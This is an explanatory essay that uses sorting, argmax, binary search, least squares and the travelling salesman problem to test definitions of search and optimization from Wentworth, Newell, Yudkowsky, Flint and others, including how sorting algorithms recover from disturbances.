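The same sorting routine can solve different optimization problems in scheduling, with only the comparator changed. Suppose a copy shop has four jobs that take 7, 2, 9 and 4 minutes, and each customer waits until their own job is finished. In that order, the customers wait 7, 9, 18 and 22 minutes, a total of 56. Sorting the jobs shortest first reduces the total to 2 + 6 + 13 + 22 = 43, the lowest possible. If the jobs have deadlines, sorting them by earliest deadline minimizes the worst delay past a deadline.

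Now suppose the 2-minute job needs the output of the 7-minute job, so the 7 must come before the 2. Shortest-first still puts the 2 before the 4 and the 4 before the 7, so no order satisfies all three rules. The best schedule is 4, 7, 2, 9, with a total of 50 minutes. A comparator could encode that order, but only after the shop had found it. A program that adds up the waiting times for all 24 orders needs only one extra check, to reject any order with the 2 before the 7. It is slower than the sort, but it still works when the kind of problem changes in this way.

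### General-purpose search

John Wentworth makes breadth part of his definition of general-purpose search. Such a process takes a problem or goal from a "fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He has human planning in mind, and describes a man whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The man did most of these things only once and still did them decently, so he can't have had a ready-made method for each.

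The definition doesn't require a process to solve every problem, which no process could do in a reasonable time. It also doesn't specify how the process works internally. For Wentworth, we evaluate a plan's consequences to check that a search has worked, and the search itself may do little of that evaluation.

One reason he wants search to handle many kinds of problems is that it calls itself on subproblems, as in the route to Seattle. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store has to find a free slot in the calendar, choose a shop near wherever they will be, and get the frozen food home before it melts. One process that accepts all these problems as inputs is more compact than a separate process for each.

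Wentworth's other reason concerns heuristics, the shortcuts that make a search efficient. Heuristics tend to be specialized, as straight-line distance helps with finding a route but not with moderating a debate. But Wentworth argues that some methods for producing them are general, so a general search doesn't need to start with a new set for every task. The best understood method is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the original. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, which suggests which directions to explore first. If we ignore everything about the grocery trip except the time it takes, only a few slots in the calendar are long enough, and the planner can pick one before considering anything else.

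The method works for the copy shop too. Without the rule that the 7 comes before the 2, a sort finds the best schedule, which takes 43 minutes in total. No schedule that obeys the rule can take less, so one that takes 50 minutes is at most 7 minutes longer than the best schedule that obeys it. Here the sort is a narrow procedure used as part of a broader search.

Wentworth uses these points to argue that training is likely to produce general-purpose search. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a network that faces varied problems can be more compact with a few general parts than with many specialised ones. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar argument for mesa-optimizers. The researcher who proposed counting candidates found the point about heuristics persuasive but disputed the one about compactness, arguing that training favours small weights, not short descriptions. The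 same researcher thought recursion would favour general-purpose search only in networks that can apply the same step repeatedly, which excluded the transformers of the time. Another commenter had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent.

Whoever is right, the argument is about which algorithms training will find. It gives researchers a reason to look for general-purpose search, but it doesn't rule out narrower processes as search. The phrase "general-purpose search" suggests that there are other kinds.

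### Tables and least squares

When a commenter objected that Wentworth's description of search covers every way of solving problems, including lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. He added that AI researchers have historically used the word "search" in this sense.

Ruling out sorting because it works on only one kind of problem requires a way to count problems. If each list is a separate problem, a table that stores the sorted versions of 5,040 lists solves 5,040 problems, which isn't obviously a small number. Merge sort solves infinitely many, since it can take any list, so sorting is extremely general. Treating all lists as one problem makes sorting as narrow as possible, but finding the shortest path between two points on a map is equally narrow when counted the same way.

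A better way to exclude tables is to compare how many problems a method solves with how long its description is. A table needs a new row for every problem, while merge sort handles any new list with the same few lines of code. This fits Wentworth's argument about compactness. But long division also handles endless problems with a few lines, so this test doesn't exclude ordinary calculation.

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's post, objected that the definition seems to include matrix inversion for least squares. Least squares fits a formula to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the formula is y = bx and the data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). No value of b fits both points, but the best one is (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) ÷ (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, which leaves a total squared error of 0.2. With several unknowns, inverting a matrix replaces dividing by 5. Like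 Gauss–Jordan elimination, this calculation finds the answer directly.

Scientists use matrix inversion to fit formulas to planetary orbits, house prices and much else, so the range of problems looks broad. Sourbut allowed that "fairly broad" might be meant to exclude the method, but the definition doesn't make this clear. He would call matrix inversion a powerful heuristic. On his account, the search happens when someone notices what kind of problem they have, recalls the method, and judges whether it will work. If the problem has too many dimensions for inversion to be practical, that person can reject the method and think of another, which the inversion routine can't do.

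Sourbut requires a search process to weigh up proposals, but he doesn't require it to handle many kinds of problem. Scanning a list for the largest item does weigh up proposals, so working on only one kind of problem doesn't rule it out.

### Generality against power

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, explained what makes one method more general than another in a 1969 essay on ill-structured problems, reprinted in NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980). He described a method as a statement of the problems it applies to, a procedure, and a justification that the procedure solves them. The larger the set of problems, the more general the method. A method's power depends on how often it finds a solution, how good the solution is, and how much time or other resources it takes.

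Newell thought one method is clearly more general than another when it applies to all of the other's problems. For example, a method for locating any physical resource is more general than one for locating warehouses. But he offered no measure of generality, and he saw nothing interesting to say about whether a method for managing inventory is more general than one for scheduling production.

By this standard, A* is more general than sorting. A* can sort a list by treating each order of the list as a place and each swap of neighbouring items as a road. The shortest route from 7, 2, 9, 4 to 2, 4, 7, 9 then takes three swaps. A sorting algorithm can't find a route across a map, whatever comparator it uses, unless the comparator does the path-finding itself. Sorting and least squares can't be ranked this way, because neither covers the other's problems.

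Newell's essay also describes a trade-off between generality and power. A procedure can exploit every extra condition in the statement of a problem. Binary search exploits the order of the list, which a procedure for unordered lists can't do. The trade-off limits how powerful a general method can be, but a narrow method needn't be as powerful as its conditions allow. Reading an ordered list from the beginning, for example, makes no use of the order.

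The most general methods are those Newell called weak methods, which need very little information about the problem. The weakest, generate-and-test, will eventually open any combination lock, but Newell noted that its power is so low that people call a cabinet with such a lock a "safe". His simplest procedure for finding an optimum adds only a record of the best candidate so far, so it is the same as scanning for the largest item.

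If search must work on many kinds of problem, that counts in favour of argmax. The same loop can pick the largest number, the cheapest of 24 routes or the best chess move, as long as it is given the options and their scores. Laird and Newell (1983), in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggested that the weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

Bennett and Dietterich point out in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* that a program can keep a single running best only if it can compare two candidates without knowing the rest. Their example is finding the point nearest to the centre of a set of points. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 9, the average of the first three is 1, so the scan keeps the 1 and drops the 2. The 9 then raises the average to 3, which makes the 2 the right answer. To solve this problem, the program has to store the numbers and go through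 them again once it knows the average.

### How methods become narrow

Darlington made sorting faster by moving the test into the generator, and Bennett and Dietterich point out that this kind of change also makes a program less general. A program could solve x + 3 = 10 by trying whole numbers until one fits, and with a different test it could also solve x² = 49. If a programmer rearranges the first equation so that the program subtracts 3 from 10, it no longer has to try numbers, but it can't solve the second equation.

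Binary search is narrow for the same reason. In *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, Dietterich and Bennett start with a program that plays a number-guessing game, like the one in Go's comments, by trying every number, and they derive binary search from it. Binary search can use only the answers it was built for ("too high", "too low" and "correct"). It can't use a hint that the number is even, but the original program can if it is given one more test.

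Newell described a similar progression from hill climbing to the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming means maximizing a weighted sum of quantities within limits that are also weighted sums, such as maximizing profit from several products within a budget. A crude hill climber changes the quantities in any direction and keeps the changes that help. If a change that helps always continues to help, the program can push a quantity as far as the limits allow in one move. A further assumption, about what happens when one quantity replaces others along the edge of the permitted region, narrows the options further. The simplex method makes these assumptions and others, and it needs to consider only a finite set of corner points.

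He thought matrix inversion had developed from search in the same way. Someone who doesn't know the method could start with the given matrix and try adding, swapping and multiplying its rows until it became the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The more they know about which operation to choose next, the closer they come to the standard algorithm. This makes it hard to separate least squares from search.

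Wentworth's hope for a search that is both broad and efficient is compatible with Newell's trade-off if the search finds conditions to exploit after it receives each problem, instead of having them built in. One way to find them is to drop constraints. Bennett and Dietterich observe that a procedure that builds a solution step by step can use many different kinds of information, while one that produces complete solutions at random can use much less. Generality therefore depends partly on how easily a method's parts can be separated.

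### How broad is broad enough?

The table sets out what each procedure needs from a problem.

| Procedure | What the problem must provide | What the procedure gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for the best option | a finite list and a score for each option | nothing beyond a comparison of scores |
| A* | places, links with costs, a start and a goal | it can leave unpromising places unexplored |
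| Merge sort | items and a consistent comparator | it never builds a wrong complete order |
| Least squares by matrix inversion | data and a formula that is linear in its unknowns | it calculates the answer directly |
| Binary search | a sequence of answers that switches at most once | it discards half the options at each probe |

Requiring a search procedure to handle a wide enough range of problems could exclude binary search and sorting while keeping A*, one of the clearest examples of search. But on finite problems, no such requirement can keep A* and exclude the scan, the simplest of these procedures.

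Even binary search applies to many kinds of problem. Suppose we want the length of the shortest route through 20 cities, in whole kilometres. The answer to "is there a route of at most D kilometres?" is no if D is less than that length and yes otherwise. Binary search can therefore find the length if something else answers the questions. The same method works for any problem whose score is a whole number within known limits. Answering the questions takes nearly all the computation, but an argmax scan also relies on something else to supply its scores.

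A stricter test could count breadth only if the process returns good plans in a reasonable time. This would test power as well as breadth, and the result would depend on the speed of the computer and the size of the problem. The scan would fail on most realistic problems. A plan with 20 independent choices and ten options for each has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

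A commenter on johnswentworth's post asked whether a program that finds open shops has to go through a database of all the options. Wentworth answered that trying out options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones. On this view, a scan can be part of general-purpose search but isn't an example of it.

A more basic objection to requiring breadth came up when one researcher defined an optimizer by how much it shortens the description of systems with other goals. A commenter replied that this was closer to a definition of a "general optimizer". A chess program full of chess-specific rules and memorized openings is hard to adapt to checkers or Go, yet it seems to optimize. The researcher answered that such a program needn't be easy to adapt, as long as its planning algorithm would help someone build an optimizer for something else.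 This requirement is much weaker than working on many kinds of problem. The copy shop's use of a sorting routine to find a lower bound shows that sorting can meet it.

The early history of AI also counts against requiring breadth. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *In Pursuit of Mind* that a program called the Logic Theorist produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem in August 1956. It used heuristic search, transforming one logical expression into another and choosing each step by rules of thumb. Users could give it different theorems to prove, so it could take many goals of one kind, like a sort with a comparator. But all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Newell and his colleagues then built the General Problem Solver because they wanted a single system that worked across many domains. They were trying to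 make search more general, which would make little sense if the Logic Theorist hadn't already been searching.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't mention breadth either. Their example of a system with the wrong objective is an agent that heads for red objects, and it may only be able to navigate mazes. A strict breadth requirement would exclude that agent and the Logic Theorist but include a loop that keeps the best item on any list.

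## Does the number of options rule them out?

Evan Hubinger spoke on AXRP of searching a "large" space. Adding that word to the definition of search would exclude sorting only when the list is very short. Finding the largest of four numbers means choosing among four options, and sorting them means choosing among 24, while a planner may face more plans than any computer could list. Argmax and sorting may seem trivial because, in cases this small, they have so few options.

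### Counting options in bits

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), measures an optimization process by how small a target it hits. The measure needs a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them. We divide the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the total number, then take minus the base-2 logarithm to get a score in bits. Each extra bit means the target is half the size. The best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits. The second best scores 2, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out, because two of the eight are at least as good and −log₂(2/8) = 2.

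Partly sorted lists also have a value in bits. We can rank the 24 orders of four numbers by how many pairs are in the wrong order, with fewer being better. The list 7, 2, 9, 4 has three such pairs, and 15 of the 24 orders have three or fewer, so its value is log₂(24/15), or about 0.7 bits. Bubble sort puts it in order with three swaps. These reduce the number of orders at least as good as the current one to 9, then 4, then 1, so the value rises to 1.4, then 2.6, then 4.6 bits.

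| Task | Options | Bits for the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 35 chess moves, a typical number | 35 | 5.1 |
| Find one item in a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Sort 10 items | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Sort 52 cards | about 8 × 10⁶⁷ | 225.6 |
| Sort 1,000 items | about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ | 8,529 |

By this measure, sorting a deck of cards is worth far more than choosing a chess move. Even choosing the best of 35 moves 40 times in a row is worth about 205 bits, less than sorting the deck. A chess program looks several moves ahead, so we could count lines of play instead of single moves. With 35 options at each move, there are about 1.8 billion six-move lines, which is worth 31 bits, but sorting just 13 items is worth 33.

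A minimum size therefore can't exclude sorting. A 20-bit minimum would also make a library sort an optimizer when it received ten items (21.8 bits) but not nine (18.5), although the same code runs both times. Hubinger and colleagues treat being an optimizer as a fact about the algorithm, so it shouldn't depend on the length of the input.

Measuring the options in bits does solve one earlier problem. Selection sort on four numbers now gets the same total whether we describe it as one choice among 24 orders or as a series of choices among 4, 3 and 2 numbers, because log₂ 24 and log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 + log₂ 2 are both about 4.6 bits.

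The baseline matters more than the number of options. Yudkowsky compares the outcome with a random selection from the space, and *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what counts as a "random try". For sorting, shuffling the list is a natural answer, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also allows a baseline of what would happen without any action. If three-quarters of the lists a program receives are already in order, a perfect sort scores only about 0.4 bits against that second baseline, however long the lists are.

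A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the more basic objection that the measure ignores the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. It gives merge sort and bogosort the same number of bits for sorting the same list. Another commenter later described this as the difference between power, which we can observe without knowing how a process works, and effort, which depends on the process.

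### Why sorting is still easy

A third commenter imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Finding the highest point seems to take a more powerful optimizer in the second landscape, but it counts as the same number of bits of optimization in both. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the structure of the space for a particular search method. A large space can be easy to search if it has a helpful structure, as the space of possible orders does for sorting.

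A page on comparison sorts from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, compares sorting to lining up unlabelled weights using only a balance scale. Each weighing has two possible results, so it can't guarantee more than one bit of information. Merge sort averages close to one bit per comparison. On 7, 2, 9, 4, its five comparisons give 1, 1, 1, 0.6 and 1 bits. On 1,000 items, it needs 8,977 comparisons in the worst case to get the 8,529 bits that identify the order, or about 0.95 bits each.

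Comparisons are this informative because order is transitive. If 2 comes before 7 and 7 comes before 9, then 2 comes before 9, so the program doesn't need to compare them.

At any point in a sort, there is a comparison that will eliminate a large share of the remaining orders, whichever answer it gives. A 1995 result showed that this share can always be at least 27.6%. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, raised that figure very slightly, the first general improvement in over 30 years. They and others suspect that the true figure is one-third. It can't be higher. If there are three items and we know only that a comes before b, then c can go first, in the middle or last. Comparing c with a leaves one order if c comes first and two if it doesn't, so the less helpful answer removes only one of the three orders.

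Even if every answer were the less helpful one and eliminated only 27.6% of the remaining orderings, sorting 1,000 items would take no more than about 18,300 comparisons. Eliminating that many each time requires finding the right pairs to compare, but merge sort needs even fewer comparisons and follows a simple fixed plan.

Checking that a list is sorted is also easy. If every item is in the right order relative to the next, the whole list is in order, so 999 comparisons are enough for 1,000 items. No other order can be better, and the check doesn't require examining any of the other orders.

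### The same orders with a different objective

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits each of a set of cities once and returns to the start. Like sorting, it involves choosing an order. *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (Andoni, Dallant and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding the order of the cities that minimizes the sum of the distances between consecutive ones. The starting point and direction of a tour don't affect its length, so there are fewer distinct options than in sorting. Specifying the best tour of 52 cities takes about 219 bits, compared with 226 for the sorted order of a deck of cards.

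If all the cities lie on a straight road, sorting them by position gives the shortest tour, even though there are as many possible orders as for the same number of cities scattered across a map. Sorting works because the distances depend only on position along the road. For scattered cities, nobody knows a comparator that always produces the shortest tour, except one that already contains the answer.

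Comparing neighbouring pairs also works less well for finding a short route than for sorting a list. Suppose four cities are at kilometres 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a road, and we want the shortest one-way route through them. The route 3, 2, 1, 4 is 5 km long. Swapping the first two cities makes it 6 km, swapping the middle two leaves it at 5, and swapping the last two makes it 6. No swap of neighbours shortens it, yet the route 1, 2, 3, 4 is only 3 km long. Bubble sort would not get stuck on the same list, because 3 and 2 are in the wrong order whatever numbers surround them, while the best order for two cities depends on the cities before and after them.

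The standard exact method also rejects options in bulk. Richard Bellman published it in 1962, and Michael Held and Richard Karp did so independently the same year. *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) explains that the opening stretch of the best tour must visit its cities in the best order, since a better order would improve the whole tour. Suppose there are 20 cities to visit after leaving home, and two partial tours have visited the same ten and ended in the same city. The other ten can follow in about 3.6 million orders, and each order adds the same distance to both partial tours. The program can therefore drop the longer partial tour and all 3.6 million ways of completing it.

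But this comparison eliminates only about one in 670 billion of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ complete orders, whereas a well-chosen comparison in a sort eliminates more than a quarter of the orders that remain. The Bellman–Held–Karp method takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 52 cities that is about 10¹⁹ steps, which would take almost 400 years at a billion steps per second. Merge sort needs at most 249 comparisons to sort 52 cards.

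*Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (Miyamoto, 2026) reports that no known method for ordinary computers replaces the 2 in 2ⁿ with a smaller number for every set of distances. Its quantum algorithm reduces the 2 to about 1.71. Ordinary computers can also get below 2 when the problem has additional structure. For example, *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to about 1.957 when the cities form two groups and every road connects one group to the other.

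Some tour-finding methods even divide the orders in the same way as a sort. Andoni and colleagues describe an approach from 2010 that groups orders by which cities come before which others. With four cities, asking whether A comes before B and whether C comes before D gives four groups of six orders. Merge sort's first two comparisons make the same division and show which group contains the sorted order. No such comparison shows which group contains the best tour, so a tour-finding program has to search all four. The grouping saves memory because the program can reuse the same space for each group.

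It can also be very hard to confirm that a tour is the shortest. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how, in March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, other researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than 0.01%. They didn't prove that his tour was the shortest until May 2004, after computations equivalent to about 85 years on one machine. Specifying an order for 24,978 items takes about as many bits as specifying a tour, roughly 329,000, but confirming that the items are sorted takes only 24,977 comparisons.

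### Could difficulty be the test?

Sorting and the travelling salesman problem have similar option spaces but seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody has proved that the travelling salesman problem is hard, though, so this difference is uncertain support for the view that only hard problems require search. Eurasia Review notes that mathematicians still don't know whether every problem with easily checked solutions also has a fast method for finding them, a question called P versus NP. A fast method for every version of the travelling salesman problem would answer it.

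Beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of hardness results had relied since 1999. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve up to three yes-or-no variables. It held that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than this, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results still hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

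*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains why the new algorithms may not help with problems whose solutions must be connected. Expressing this requirement as 3-SAT conditions takes so many extra variables that the gain disappears. A tour has a similar requirement, because it must form one loop rather than several.

If someone found a fast method for the travelling salesman problem, the number of tours would stay the same, but finding the best one might become as routine as sorting. Finding the best tour would then no longer require search under a definition based on difficulty. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had a similar argument about checkers. One observed that a program can now play provably correct checkers, and suggested that, by the reasoning in the discussion, checkers requires no optimization power. Another replied that it would be very odd to call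 something an optimization problem only until we have the solution.

We can't use the amount of work per bit either. Finding a target in an unordered list of a million items can take a million checks, or about 50,000 per bit, while sorting 1,000 items takes about one comparison per bit. Like counting candidates, this test would make a simple scan much more of a search than sorting is.

### Where the bits come from

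NicholasKees and janus suggest a more useful question, which is where the optimization comes from. They say we can think of a process that finds a solution among 2ᴺ candidates as doing N bits of optimization. Those bits might come from work at run time, from structure already in the input, or from what the designer knew.

Merge sort gets all 4.6 bits for 7, 2, 9, 4 by comparing the numbers at run time. A designer who knows more about the input can reduce this work. EPFL's page mentions sorts that avoid the usual minimum number of comparisons by using other operations. For example, if the list contains each whole number from 1 to 1,000 exactly once, a program can put each number x into position x. It gets the same 8,529 bits with 1,000 moves and no comparisons, because the designer knew that each number is its position in the sorted list.

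Binary search relies on its input being in order. It finds one item in an ordered list of a million with at most 20 probes, each giving about one bit of information about the item's position. Without the order, getting the same 20 bits could take a million checks. Something must first put the list in order, and specifying that order takes about 18.5 million bits. Merge sort can do it with at most 19 million comparisons, so if every lookup is a worst case, sorting first takes less total work once there are at least 19 lookups.

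A table of stored answers and a bottle cap get nearly all their bits from their designers, while merge sort and a planner both do much of their selecting at run time. The source of the bits therefore distinguishes the table and the bottle cap from merge sort, but it doesn't distinguish merge sort from a planner.

NicholasKees and janus add that a process can get many bits by describing its options more compactly. Chess masters remember a common arrangement of pawns as a single unit, which ignores most of the ways the pieces could be arranged. This makes real positions easier to remember, but the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. The bits come from what the player learned in earlier games, and they depend on structure in the positions.

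Yudkowsky's post suggests why people are reluctant to credit a sorting algorithm with any optimization. When an obvious program computes many solutions, people find all the solutions together no more impressive than writing the program. His example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, but the program still has to choose moves in every game. Merge sort has been a standard method for decades, so people aren't impressed by its output. Yudkowsky warns against using impressiveness as the basic measure, because it depends on what people find easy.

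### Stored and generated options

We could ask whether the options exist before the procedure starts, instead of counting them. Mitchell distinguished looking up stored data from searches that create their candidates as they go. Allen Newell made a similar distinction between problem search, which builds the situations it examines, and knowledge search, which looks through an existing memory for something useful. NicholasKees and janus say that the candidates in a search are generally implicit in the statement of the problem.

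This helps to explain why argmax and binary search seem so limited. If the options have to be in memory, there can't be many of them. Choosing one item from a list of a trillion gives at most 40 bits, fewer than sorting 16 items gives. A planner that builds its options as it needs them doesn't have this limit.

But requiring generated options would exclude the wrong procedures. The usual scan and binary search would fail, because their options are the items in a list. Sorting would pass, since no memory could hold all 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders of a deck of cards, and merge sort never lists them. Requiring a search to generate several complete options and reject all but one would exclude merge sort, but it would also bring back the problems with counting candidates.

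Binary search also passes if the program computes each item when it needs it, as in the earlier example of finding which number has the square 25. Using the same rule for which half to keep, it can find a 300-digit square root in about 1,000 steps, selecting from around 10³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could store.

It also isn't always clear whether a program's options are stored or generated. A simple chess program might generate 35 legal moves, store them in a list with a score for each, and scan the list for the highest score. The program as a whole generates its options, but they are already stored when the scan starts.

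Exact methods for the travelling salesman problem can either store partial results or recompute them. The Bellman–Held–Karp method stores the best route for every set of cities it might have visited, so its time and memory both grow roughly as 2ⁿ for n cities. Andoni and colleagues compare it with a 1987 method that uses very little memory but takes about 4ⁿ steps, because it recomputes stretches of the tour instead of storing them. For 20 cities, that is about a trillion steps instead of a million, ignoring smaller factors. Both methods are certain to find the shortest tour, and it would be strange to call the second more of a search because it keeps less in memory.

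## Do sorting algorithms recover when they are disturbed?

*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system without reference to internal search. The system only has to keep moving toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a broader "basin of attraction", despite disturbances. By this test, some sorting algorithms are optimizing systems and others aren't, although they all return the same list.

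One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a team building a house inside a sealed chamber. If someone removes a few walls at night, the team rebuilds them. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap is not one either, because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

The main example from computing is Flint's square-root program, which starts with an estimate of 1. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program runs, the next two estimates are about 2.92 and 2.84, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a central variable.

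Flint counts every number the computer can store as a starting state for this program, but the basin is narrower than that. Any estimate from 0.01 to 15 works. Overwriting the estimate with −1 leads to −1.414, and overwriting it with 0 stops the program at once, because the slope there is zero. From 100, the next step overshoots to about −3,900, and later estimates are even further away. These failures don't disqualify the program, since Flint accepts that every basin has an edge.

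A review posted under *The ground of optimization* argues that the definition's words about disturbance are redundant, because a disturbed system that is still in its basin will reach the target anyway. That is true if the basin covers every state the program could be in, including its counters and half-finished lists. Every correct sort reaches the right order from every starting list, but sorts differ in what they do from states that an undisturbed run would never reach.

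### Swapping two items halfway through

Bubble sort usually recovers if it makes full passes through the list until one of them needs no swaps. On 7, 2, 9, 4, the first pass produces 2, 7, 4, 9. If someone then swaps the 2 and the 9, the list becomes 9, 7, 4, 2, which is in reverse order. Three more passes sort it, and a fourth makes no swaps, so the program stops. Only a change during that last pass can go uncorrected. If someone swaps the 2 and the 4 just after the program has compared them, the program makes no swaps in the rest of the pass and returns 4, 2, 7, 9.

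Programmers often make bubble sort faster by skipping the end of the list, where earlier passes have already put the largest items. This version doesn't recover from the same disturbance. It never checks the last position again, so it returns 4, 7, 9, 2.

Selection sort has the same weakness. After two rounds, it has turned 7, 2, 9, 4 into 2, 4, 9, 7 and treats the first two positions as finished. If someone then swaps the 2 and the 4, the third round puts the 7 before the 9 and the result is 4, 2, 7, 9. Swapping the 9 and the 7 instead would do no harm, because the program hasn't sorted them yet.

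Merge sort first produces the sorted halves 2, 7 and 4, 9. If someone reverses the first half to 7, 2, the merge outputs 4, 7, 2, 9, with the 2 in third place instead of first. Swapping the 2 and the 4 between the original halves doesn't affect the result, because 4, 7 and 2, 9 are both in order. Merge sort is fast partly because it never rechecks the order within a half, but this also means it can't detect when that order has changed.

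These results don't divide the algorithms into clear groups. Flint says a system doesn't have to withstand every kind of disturbance, and that robustness comes in degrees. Selection sort withstands changes to the unfinished part of its list, so it is more robust than the billiard table.

A programmer can also easily make a sort recover, for example by putting merge sort in a loop that checks the result and sorts again if anything is out of order. Computer scientists have designed more efficient versions. *Exploiting non-constant safe memory in resilient algorithms and data structures* (2013) describes a merge sort for computers whose memory sometimes corrupts data. If corruption during one merge leaves an item out of order, the next merge detects the item, sets it aside and then puts it in the right place. *Selection in the Presence of Memory Faults* (2012) describes a similar method for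 quicksort. Whether a sort recovers therefore depends on whether it rechecks the order of its items, and programmers can add that check to almost any sorting method.

### Overwriting a scan or a binary search

A scan for the largest number in the list 3, 9, 4, 7 stores only the largest number it has found so far. If someone changes the stored number to 3 just after the scan has stored the 9, the scan continues through the 4 and the 7 and returns 7. Making the same change before the scan reaches the 9 doesn't affect the result. If someone changes the stored number to 100, the scan returns 100, which isn't in the list.

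Binary search keeps track of the two ends of the range that could still contain the target. When it looks for 16 in 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38, the first probe narrows the range to the last three positions. If someone then resets the range to the whole list, the program repeats a probe and still finds 16. If someone instead moves the lower end up by one position, the range no longer includes 16, so the program probes 23, runs out of positions and reports failure. The range can only shrink, so binary search never gets back a position that was wrongly ruled out.

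Flint's test therefore mostly excludes both procedures in their usual form, as many people would like. But it also excludes some clear searches. For example, the short tree search for the counter-taking game checks both possible moves to work out that a player facing three counters will lose, and it gives the wrong answer if someone reverses one of those intermediate results. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes the test, although it doesn't search for anything.

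The test is also little help in finding search inside a neural network. Flint says a network that identifies faces in a single pass from input to output is not an optimizing system. That would rule out the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but also a chess network that compares several lines of play within one pass. Flint could still count the chess network and the board together as an optimizing system, since the network will plan from the new position if someone moves a piece.

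### Faulty comparisons and changing orders

A disturbance can affect the comparisons instead of the list. Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, sorted shuffled decks of 52 cards with a comparison routine that gave a random answer 10% of the time. The error score was the sum of the cards' distances from their proper positions, which is 1,352 for a reversed deck. Averaged over 1,000 decks, bubble sort had a far lower score than quicksort or merge sort. The documentation for *tensort*, a package of sorting routines on Hackage, gives figures of 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort in a test of this kind.

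Ackley explains that bubble sort's repeated comparisons repair many of the faults, and that its short moves limit the damage from the rest. But bubble sort needs 2,601 comparisons to make 51 full passes through a deck, more than ten times merge sort's maximum. When Ackley had the two faster sorts make each comparison six times and use the most common answer, they became competitive with bubble sort. Elmenreich (2009), in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, also found a general trade-off between accuracy and the number of comparisons, though merge sort did better than some other algorithms on one measure without doing worse on the other.

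Repeating comparisons helps less when the faults aren't independent. In another of Ackley's tests, the faulty routine also repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, but merge sort's was over 650, and it was still over 250 after making each comparison six times.

In *Quadratic Time Algorithms Appear to be Optimal for Sorting Evolving Data*, Besa, Devanny and colleagues (2018) studied disturbances that never stop. They ran each algorithm repeatedly on 1,000 items and swapped two neighbouring items in the true order after every comparison, as when one tennis player overtakes another in the rankings. Quicksort's error levelled off sooner, but bubble sort and insertion sort ended up with fewer pairs in the wrong order. The quicksort variants tended to do better only when there were more than 50 swaps per comparison. None of the algorithms can keep the list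 perfectly sorted under these conditions, but with enough repetition even quicksort keeps returning it to a nearly sorted state.

### Numbers that sort themselves

The best-known experiments on disturbed sorts come from biology. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used sorting as a simple model of how a growing body puts its organs in the right order. Tadpoles with scrambled facial features, for example, can still develop into frogs with normal faces. Instead of one program that moves all the numbers, each number is a "cell" that follows its own copy of a rule. There were three rules:

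- **Bubble:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger.
- **Insertion:** a cell swaps only with its left neighbour, and only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- **Selection:** a cell first aims for the leftmost position. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger, and otherwise aims one position further right.

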